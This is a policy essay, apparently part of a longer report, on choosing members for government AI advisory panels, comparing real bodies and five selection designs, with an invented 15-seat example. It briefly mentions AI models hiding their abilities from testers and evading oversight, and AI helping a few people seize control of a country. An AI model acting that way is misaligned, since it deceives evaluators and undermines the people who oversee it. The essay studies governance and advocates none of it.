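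Civil liberties groups and academics objected in an open letter that the task force leaned heavily towards industry and left too little room for human rights. Some of the critics later refused to take part in the official process and started their own "People's Consultation on AI". The government had said that members would consult their own networks, and it ran an online consultation for everyone else, which drew more than 11,000 responses. The online consultation gave people a real opportunity to comment, but an organiser had to summarise their responses, whereas each task force member could put recommendations directly to the minister.

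A count of industry seats also doesn't show that the task force included people from both the catastrophic-risk and present-day-risk camps. Sam Ramadori, who sat under the security theme, helps to run LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI. He is probably the task force's clearest catastrophic-risk specialist. Taylor Owen of McGill University, who studies online harms and platform regulation, was closer to the present-day-risk camp. The critics complained mainly about numbers and about which organisations the minister had left out.

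### Which kinds of balance the rules require

The tables compare these bodies, first by membership and then by rules and output. The company counts include people who also have university posts.

| Body | Who chose the members | Size | From companies | Catastrophic-risk specialists | Present-day-risk specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | 40 | 8 | Bengio; Lu and Nickel uncertain | At least 4, including Livingstone and Korolova |
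| NAIAC, 2022 | Commerce secretary | 27 | 12 | Clark, uncertain | Several, including Haven and Pasquale |
| Homeland Security board, 2024 | Homeland security secretary | 22 | 13 | Altman and Amodei, both uncertain | About 5 |
| President's science council, 2026 | President | First 13 | 12 | None obvious | None obvious |
| California's advisers, 2026 | Governor | 4 | 0 | Hadfield | Nelson |
| Canada's task force, 2025 | AI minister | 26 | About half | Ramadori | Owen |

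| Body | Balance written into the rules | Conflicts of interest | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Regions, sex, disciplines, levels of development | Members disclose them to the UN | Annual report and briefs |
| International AI Safety Report | One nominee per government or organisation; diverse expertise | Not part of the rules on balance | Research review |
| EU scientific panel | Sex and countries | No ties to AI providers; public declarations | Technical advice and formal alerts |
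| NAIAC and the science council | Points of view and functions, under FACA | Federal ethics rules for individual members | Reports to the president |
| Homeland Security board | Private sector, academia and government | Set by the department | Advice on infrastructure |

Geography and sex are the most common requirements outside the United States and are also the easiest to check. Expertise is the next most common. FACA is the only one of these rules that requires a balance of viewpoints, but it doesn't specify on which questions, so none of the rules requires a balance of views on AI risk.

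The rules don't predict the mix of views very well either. FACA covers the science council, whose first 13 members didn't obviously include a specialist in either kind of risk. California's governor had no comparable rule and chose at least one specialist in each. On most of these bodies, the appointing official's interest in the question seems to have mattered more than the written criteria, and the next official may not share that interest.

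## Ways to compose an AI panel when experts are split

An official who wants a real mix of views on an AI panel still has to decide how many seats each view gets. Four rules are common:

| Rule | Whom it rewards | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers for each camp | Camps with a name and well-known spokespeople | Split your own camp in two |
| Proportion to expert opinion | The current majority | Choose who counts as an expert, or what the survey asks |
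| Expertise the mandate requires | People whose work matches the job description | Write the description around your favourites |
| Representation of affected groups | Groups that are already organised | Choose a friendly organisation to speak for the group |

Giving each camp equal numbers requires someone to decide how many camps there are, though it may sound like the fairest rule. On a 15-seat panel with a neutral chair, two camps would get seven seats each. If people who doubt catastrophic risk persuaded the official that doubters in industry and doubters in universities were separate camps, a three-way split of all 15 seats would give the doubters ten and their opponents five. The rule also leaves out people who take both kinds of risk seriously, and it gives candidates a reason to sound more partisan than they are.

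Proportional seating requires the official to measure expert opinion, and Field's survey showed how much the result depends on the choice of experts and questions. It is also imprecise on a small panel. One seat out of 15 is 6.7% of the total, so a view that 2% of experts hold gets either no seat or more than three times its share.

Selecting members by expertise is probably the easiest rule to defend in court, given what happened in the vaccine case. But an official can still rig the panel beforehand, when she writes the mandate. If she asks for "experience of deploying advanced AI at scale", she will get mostly company employees without formally excluding anyone.

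Representation works best for groups that have their own organisations, such as unions. The official can still choose a compliant organisation, or one that takes money from the companies concerned, as some patient groups on FDA committees have done. The rule also helps little with catastrophic risk, because it affects everyone.

### False balance and mistaken majorities

If 14 of every 15 experts agree, a panel that splits its seats evenly gives the dissenters far too much weight. Its members may know this, but readers of its report may not. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers can correct for false balance when they know exactly how many experts are on each side.

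In three studies, about 800 people recruited online estimated films' overall scores from a count of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Some also read one excerpt each from the most positive and most negative reviews, and knew the excerpts had been chosen this way. This group was somewhat worse at telling films that critics agreed were good from films that divided the critics. The effect was fairly small, but larger when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it.

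In a fourth study, 393 people saw how a panel of economists had divided over one of four statements. For instance, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. People who also read one comment from each side saw less agreement among the economists and were less likely to think it was enough to guide government policy. But the comments made little difference on questions that divided the economists, such as the minimum wage.

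Koehler didn't test scientific topics, and a minister's staff might read more carefully than the participants, who were paid 25 cents for an online task. Research on climate coverage supports the same conclusion, though. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) describes a study in which false balance could make people doubt a scientific consensus. According to the university's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, participants gave climate change deniers less weight after reading a statement emphasising how broadly experts agreed.

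Whether an AI panel is falsely balanced depends on the question being considered. Many of the experts in Field's survey who thought catastrophic risks were overstated still wanted technical researchers to be concerned about them. If a panel gave sceptics a fair share of the seats but included only sceptics who rejected that concern, the concern would look much less widely shared than it is.

The main objection to proportional seating is that it can entrench a mistaken majority. For example, a panel that mirrored the biosecurity experts' forecasts of AI's virology skills would have been mostly wrong about what existing models could do. The mistake could also last, because a panel that considers a danger remote is unlikely to recommend research on it. Fewer people would then specialise in the subject, and the next survey would seem to justify giving them even fewer seats.

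Minority views are usually wrong, and the five sceptics on the Energy Department's climate panel show what can happen when an official indulges one. But officials don't need panel seats to measure opinion, because a survey of several hundred experts does that better and more cheaply. A panel is more useful for testing arguments, which requires capable defenders of each serious position, including some that few people hold. Roughly, a position is serious if a qualified person can defend it in writing and say what evidence would change her mind.

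The panel could then print the survey results next to its own division of opinion. Koehler's findings suggest that this won't fully correct readers' impressions. The survey results should therefore go in the summary, where people will see them, and a lone dissenter should get less space than the majority.

### One mixed panel with a published balance plan

The simplest design puts everybody on the same panel and makes the official show her reasoning:

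1. Before considering any names, she lists the questions the panel must answer and the main positions on each.
2. She publishes the list, along with the expertise the panel needs, and invites nominations.
3. Every candidate answers the same written questions about the disagreements.
4. She publishes the proposed members, with a grid showing what expertise and which position each would bring, and asks for comments.
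5. She makes the appointments and explains any departure from the plan.

Agencies have used most of these steps, though rarely together. EPA staff draw up membership grids, and the National Academies let the public comment on people they intend to appoint. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) compared 11 federal panels with unusual selection procedures. Only one, the EPA's Chemical Safety Advisory Committee, posted its nominations publicly. For another, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, the official who ran the vaccine programme had to consult the National Academy of Sciences on whether candidates were qualified. The report could not identify a best practice because the panels' methods and purposes differ too much for their results to be compared easily.

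A plan is most likely to fail by relying on phrases like "diverse perspectives", which any 15 people would satisfy. Asking candidates for their opinions is also risky because an official could use the answers to screen out people she disagrees with. Publishing the answers would make such screening easier to spot.

Filling the panel would probably take six months to a year. ACIP's usual two years would be too slow for AI.

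A hostile appointer can ignore a voluntary plan, although this gives critics evidence for a lawsuit. Congress could write the plan into law, as it sometimes does when it reserves seats for particular groups. The National Academies' *Science and Technology in the National Interest* (2005) cautions that stricter limits on whom the executive may choose could violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers get their jobs. A law that lists the kinds of expertise and opinion a panel needs seems safer than one that lets Congress or an outside group pick the people.

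### Separate panels for catastrophic and present-day risks

A government could instead appoint one panel on catastrophic risks and another on present-day risks. Each panel would write a short list of proposals, with the cost of each and the evidence for it. A joint body, with perhaps four members from each panel and a chair from neither, would then rank the proposals against a fixed budget.

The IPCC works a little like this, with separate working groups on climate science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it, and a synthesis report that draws on all three. The UN's AI panel has also begun to give each concern its own brief. Specialists get more done when they don't have to justify their subject at every meeting, and a discrimination lawyer has little to add to a discussion of whether a model can hide its abilities from testers.

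But this design encourages group polarisation, so each panel should include two or three people who doubt its premise. Some risks would also not clearly belong to either panel. For example, AI could help a few people gradually take control of a country through harms that each look minor, and each panel might leave that risk to the other.

Eight people and a chair must also settle the hardest disagreement, in less time than a single panel would have had. They might simply give each side half the money. Requiring them to rank all the proposals together and fund the best first would make an even split harder. But they would then need an agreed way to compare a small chance of disaster with an injustice that is certain to happen, and the experts in the Delphi study struggled to make that comparison.

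Two panels need roughly twice the staff, and the joint stage could add three to six months. A hostile official can also abolish the panel whose subject he dislikes and keep the other, much as the EPA dropped its fine-particle panel. To silence half of a mixed panel, he would have to remove those members one by one.

### An evidence panel and a policy panel

The government can also appoint one panel to assess the evidence and another to recommend policy.

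The best-known American proposal for this came from a group of 13 people assembled by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. The group included executives of DuPont and ExxonMobil and the head of the Union of Concerned Scientists. In their *Science For Policy Project Interim Report* (2009), they complained that all sides present disputes over values as disputes over science. They wanted agencies to decide first whether a committee would handle questions of science or policy. A committee that dealt only with science would generally consist only of people with relevant scientific expertise, while a policy committee would include some of those people among others.

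An evidence panel could still give limited comments on a policy. Officials might decide how much risk is acceptable and ask the panel whether a proposed standard would keep the risk within that limit. For example, a minister could set a maximum acceptable chance that a released model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the panel could say whether a particular test would detect models that exceeded it.

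*Bipartisan Panel of Industry, NGO and Academic Experts Proposes New Rules* (Pielke, 2009) reproduced the August announcement of the project's final recommendations. Members of science committees would serve as special government employees and publicly disclose much more about their backgrounds. Agencies would try to avoid appointing anyone with a financial conflict, would have to justify any exceptions publicly, and would never let such a person be chair. The project treated bias separately and didn't think publishing an opinion should disqualify anyone, provided that the committee as a whole had diverse perspectives and its members kept an open mind.

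The main objection is that values also affect the evidence. The Bipartisan Policy Center's group conceded that scientists sometimes make value choices in their work and that these can be hard to separate from the science. Separating them is especially hard for AI. If an evidence panel accepts only observed harm, it will find a lot of evidence about biased hiring software and almost none about extinction. If it also accepts theoretical arguments, it makes a choice that many experts dispute. The interim report also defined "science" as the natural and physical sciences and engineering, which would exclude most of the economists and sociologists who study present-day risks from an AI panel.

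The evidence panel needs a mix of views as well as qualifications. The Bipartisan Policy Center's group suggested asking what further science would change the policy debate, and how. If two members of an AI panel would still disagree about licensing no matter what the next safety test found, the policy panel should probably take over.

This design could easily take an extra six months if the policy panel waits for the evidence panel to finish, though less if the evidence panel releases findings one at a time. The design gives moderate protection against a hostile appointer, who can still fill the policy panel with allies, but everyone will be able to see if they contradict the evidence panel. If the appointer puts allies on both panels, separating evidence from policy would make their advice look more scientific than it is.

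### Nomination by opposing camps

If neither camp trusts the official, each could nominate members, and a neutral chair could run the panel. The 2023 collaboration on AI risk suggests that such a panel should aim to explain the disagreement instead of ending it.

The "science court" took the idea further. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz objected that members of advisory committees often had preconceived ideas and weren't accountable to the public. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, traces what he proposed instead. Advocates would argue each side of a scientific dispute in front of separate judges, who would leave moral and political questions alone and publish their decision. Kantrowitz later added cross-examination. In 1976 a White House task force that he chaired worked out the details:

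- Interested groups would apply to argue a side, and the court would select among them much as agencies select contractors.
- The judges would be scientists from neighbouring disciplines who weren't involved in the dispute, as Banks (1980) explains in a review of the proposal.
- The final statement would list what the two sides agreed on, what they disputed and how the judges ruled on it, and where nobody had enough evidence for a ruling.

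More than 250 people attended a meeting about the plan that September. Jurs reports that critics called it "profoundly naive, internally inconsistent, and inherently unworkable". One of them, Barry Casper, argued that even choosing the significant questions involves political and value judgments. Richard Talbott noted that anyone able to follow a technical dispute has probably taken a side already. Others thought advocates would try to win instead of finding the truth, or that a court's ruling would intimidate dissenting scientists. Political support faded after the November election. People later suggested using the court in a dispute over a power line in Minnesota, but nobody ever tried it on a controversy of that size.

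We therefore don't know whether a science court would work. For AI, the judges could come from statistics, nuclear safety or epidemiology, and they might assess a particular safety test quite well. I expect much less from a trial of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because the judges would mostly have to report that there isn't enough evidence to decide. The three-part statement is worth borrowing whether or not a panel uses a science court.

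Agencies have used a different version of this design, negotiated rulemaking, for decades. Representatives of the interests a regulation will affect try to agree on a draft with the agency. *Publication of notice; applications for membership on committees*, a section of the United States Code, requires the agency to publish the interests it has identified and the people it proposes to represent them. Anyone significantly affected who feels unrepresented then has at least 30 days to apply for a seat or nominate somebody else. The committee can have up to 25 members, or more if balance requires it.

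The law also provides a way to choose a neutral chair. The agency nominates a facilitator, but the committee must approve the choice by consensus. If the committee rejects all the agency's nominees, it chooses its own facilitator, again by consensus. An AI panel could easily copy this procedure and add a deadline and a fallback, such as drawing lots between the last two names.

*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) found little sign that negotiated rulemaking saved time or prevented lawsuits, the two benefits its supporters expected. By the end of 1996, agencies had completed 35 negotiated rules, which took 835 days on average, and had abandoned 13 other attempts. The EPA's 12 negotiated rules took 1,013 days on average, compared with 1,108 for a broader group of substantial EPA rules, but the difference disappeared when Coglianese included three that were still unfinished. Six of the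 12 were challenged in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules overall. Philip Harter, who defended negotiated rulemaking, called Coglianese's method of measuring time "fundamentally flawed". The number of rules is also small, and agencies may have negotiated over unusually contentious subjects, though Coglianese considered this and didn't think it explained his results.

Freeman and Langbein make a stronger case for negotiation. They looked beyond time and lawsuits and concluded that it was better at generating information, helping people learn and building trust. But they define legitimacy as how acceptable a rule is to the people who helped develop it, which leaves out everyone else. In 1991, for example, the EPA brokered a deal between environmental groups and the owners of a power plant near the Grand Canyon. Irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity hadn't taken part,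 and they later sued.

The United States Code's *Determination of need for negotiated rulemaking committee* requires an agency considering negotiation to ask whether the rule will significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests. A rule on how AI companies report incidents might pass that test, but a rule meant to prevent human extinction wouldn't. The camps in the AI debate also have no membership lists or elected leaders. An official who decides which organisation nominates panellists for the catastrophic-risk camp has already chosen much of the panel, and organisations are likely to nominate their most combative people. Only a law that named the nominating organisations would hinder a hostile appointer, and its list would soon be out of date.

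### Random selection from a vetted pool

With a lottery, the official still sets the criteria but can't pick individuals. She invites nominations, checks qualifications and conflicts of interest, and publishes a pool of perhaps 60 people. Someone else then draws 15 names and a few reserves in public.

None of the AI bodies described earlier chose its members by lot. The closest precedent is the set of medical panels that Shekelle and colleagues drew at random. Those panels sometimes reached different conclusions, so an AI panel's conclusions would depend partly on who was drawn. But chance affects any panel's conclusions, and after a public draw nobody could accuse the official of arranging the membership.

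A plain lottery can easily miss a minority. Suppose six of the 60 people in the pool expect AI to escape human control within ten years. The chance that a draw of 15 includes none of them is:

(45 × 44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 16%

That is about one draw in six. To avoid this, the official can sort the pool by expertise and views and hold a separate draw for each kind of seat. The medical researchers did the same by specialty.

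Vetting 60 people takes far more work than vetting 15, and many of them will decline to be in the pool if they probably won't serve. An agency starting from nothing might need nine months, but it could later fill a vacancy from the pool in a few days.

A lottery is the best of the five designs at stopping an official from choosing 15 friends or quietly replacing members as their terms end. But a hostile official could still stack the pool. If 50 of the 60 people in it agree with him, the draw will give him a majority that appears to be due to chance. An outside body should therefore approve the pool, or at least publish the spread of opinion in it before the draw.

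### Combining the designs

For most governments, one mixed panel with a published plan is probably the best starting point. It puts people who disagree about priorities in the same room, which separate panels don't, and it needs no new institution. The official can then add parts of the other designs. A government that expects a hostile successor should rely more on lotteries and outside approval, even though they take longer.

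The table shows what supports each recommendation. "Studies" means research that measured an effect, usually in another field, and "cases" means governments or courts have tried something similar.

| Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|
| List the disagreements before looking at names | Judgment, with some support from court cases that turned on what an agency had written down |
| Set a minimum standard of expertise for each seat, and consider views only among people who meet it | Cases, mainly the vaccine ruling |
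| Mix professions within the panel | Studies of medical panels, which found that professions differ but not that mixed panels are more accurate |
| Give each major view at least three seats | Judgment; studies of conformity suggest that lone dissenters often give in, but not that three is the right number |
| Let the public comment on proposed members | Cases; nobody seems to have measured the effect |
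| Draw lots between equally suitable candidates | Judgment |
| Let the members approve the chair | Cases, from negotiated rulemaking |
| Report findings separately from recommendations | Judgment, including the Bipartisan Policy Center's |
| Publish a survey of experts next to the panel's own split | Studies of false balance in films, economics and climate coverage |

### Filling 15 seats: an illustration

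The government department and candidates in this example are invented. The department wants advice on rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its panel will recommend which tests developers must run before release, which incidents they must report, and who should be liable when a model causes harm.

The official asks every candidate how likely AI is to kill a million people by 2050 if governments make no new rules, which harms the first rules should address, and what evidence would change the candidate's mind. She uses the answers to sort candidates into four groups: those who would address catastrophic risks first, those who would address present-day risks first, those who give both about equal weight, and those who think the case for new rules is weak. Then she plans the seats:

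| Expertise | Catastrophic first | Present-day first | Equal weight | Weak case for rules | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and testing advanced models | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Controlling autonomous systems | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity and biosecurity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Discrimination, consumer harm and work | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Regulation and liability | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
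| Economics of the AI industry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety rules in aviation or nuclear power | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 15 |

The plan gives every group at least three members and keeps each well short of the eight votes needed for a majority. It isn't proportional to any survey. The official also tries not to infer people's opinions from their job titles, so she requires one of the model builders to be someone who puts present-day risks first. Thirteen seats are straightforward to fill. When two candidates suit a seat equally well, she draws lots.

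The second seat for controlling autonomous systems is harder to fill, because the most accomplished candidate is not the one who would best balance the panel's views. The most accomplished is a researcher who has published widely on how models evade oversight and thinks humans could well lose control of AI. Among candidates who consider the case for new rules weak, the best is an engineer who has tested self-driving vehicles for ten years and written a detailed critique of arguments about loss of control, but she knows less about language models than the researcher does.

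The department had required candidates for the seat to have at least five years of research or testing on systems that act without constant human direction. Both candidates meet that standard. Another specialist in the same row already thinks loss of control is likely, so the researcher would add fewer new arguments than the engineer. The official chooses the engineer. If no sceptic had met the standard, she would have appointed the researcher and invited a critic to give evidence, because giving a seat to someone who can't follow the technical discussion would create false balance without helping the panel.

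For the third seat for discrimination, consumer harm and work, expertise and the planned balance favor one candidate, while representation of affected groups favors another. The plan calls for someone who gives both kinds of risk equal weight, and a professor who audits software for bias fits that description. The other candidate is a nurses' union official who has handled dozens of complaints about a hospital assistant built on a frontier model. She has no research record, and she would put present-day risks first, which would give members with that view a fifth seat.

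If the panel only assessed evidence, the professor should get the seat. But it will recommend who pays when a model causes harm, so people who live with the consequences have a claim to be on it. The other two members in that row are a discrimination lawyer and a consumer advocate, and neither has worked anywhere that uses these models. The official therefore appoints the union official as a representative member and asks the professor to give evidence. This leaves three people in the equal-weight group, the minimum she had set.

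Before announcing the names, she checks the panel against a disagreement that she didn't use to choose it, namely whether developers should need a licence. Six members favour licensing, five oppose it and four are undecided. If 13 had been on the same side, she would have reconsidered some of the seats. The department then publishes this explanation:

> The department has appointed 15 people to advise on rules for the most capable AI models. Experts disagree about the risks, so we chose members who can make the main arguments well. Four would prioritise catastrophic risks, five would prioritise harm that AI already causes, three give both equal weight, and three think the case for new rules is weak. These numbers don't show how common each view is among experts. The panel will publish a separate survey on that. Two choices were difficult. For a seat on controlling autonomous systems, we preferred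 an engineer who is sceptical about loss of control to a more widely published researcher, because another member already holds the researcher's view. For a seat on harm to the public, we preferred a nurses' union official to an expert on biased software, because the panel will recommend who should pay for harm and had no member who had seen these systems used at work. As a result, present-day harm has one more seat than we planned. Members' answers to our questions, their employers and their sources of funding are on our website.

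A safety organisation might still say that the department passed over the best-qualified researcher, and a company might ask why only three of the 15 members doubt the need for new rules. But they would be arguing about the department's actual reasons, and they could check its numbers. A later minister might let all four members who prioritise catastrophic risks leave when their terms end, and replace them with people who doubt the need for new rules. Anyone could then compare the new panel with this one and see that the doubters had gone from three seats to seven.
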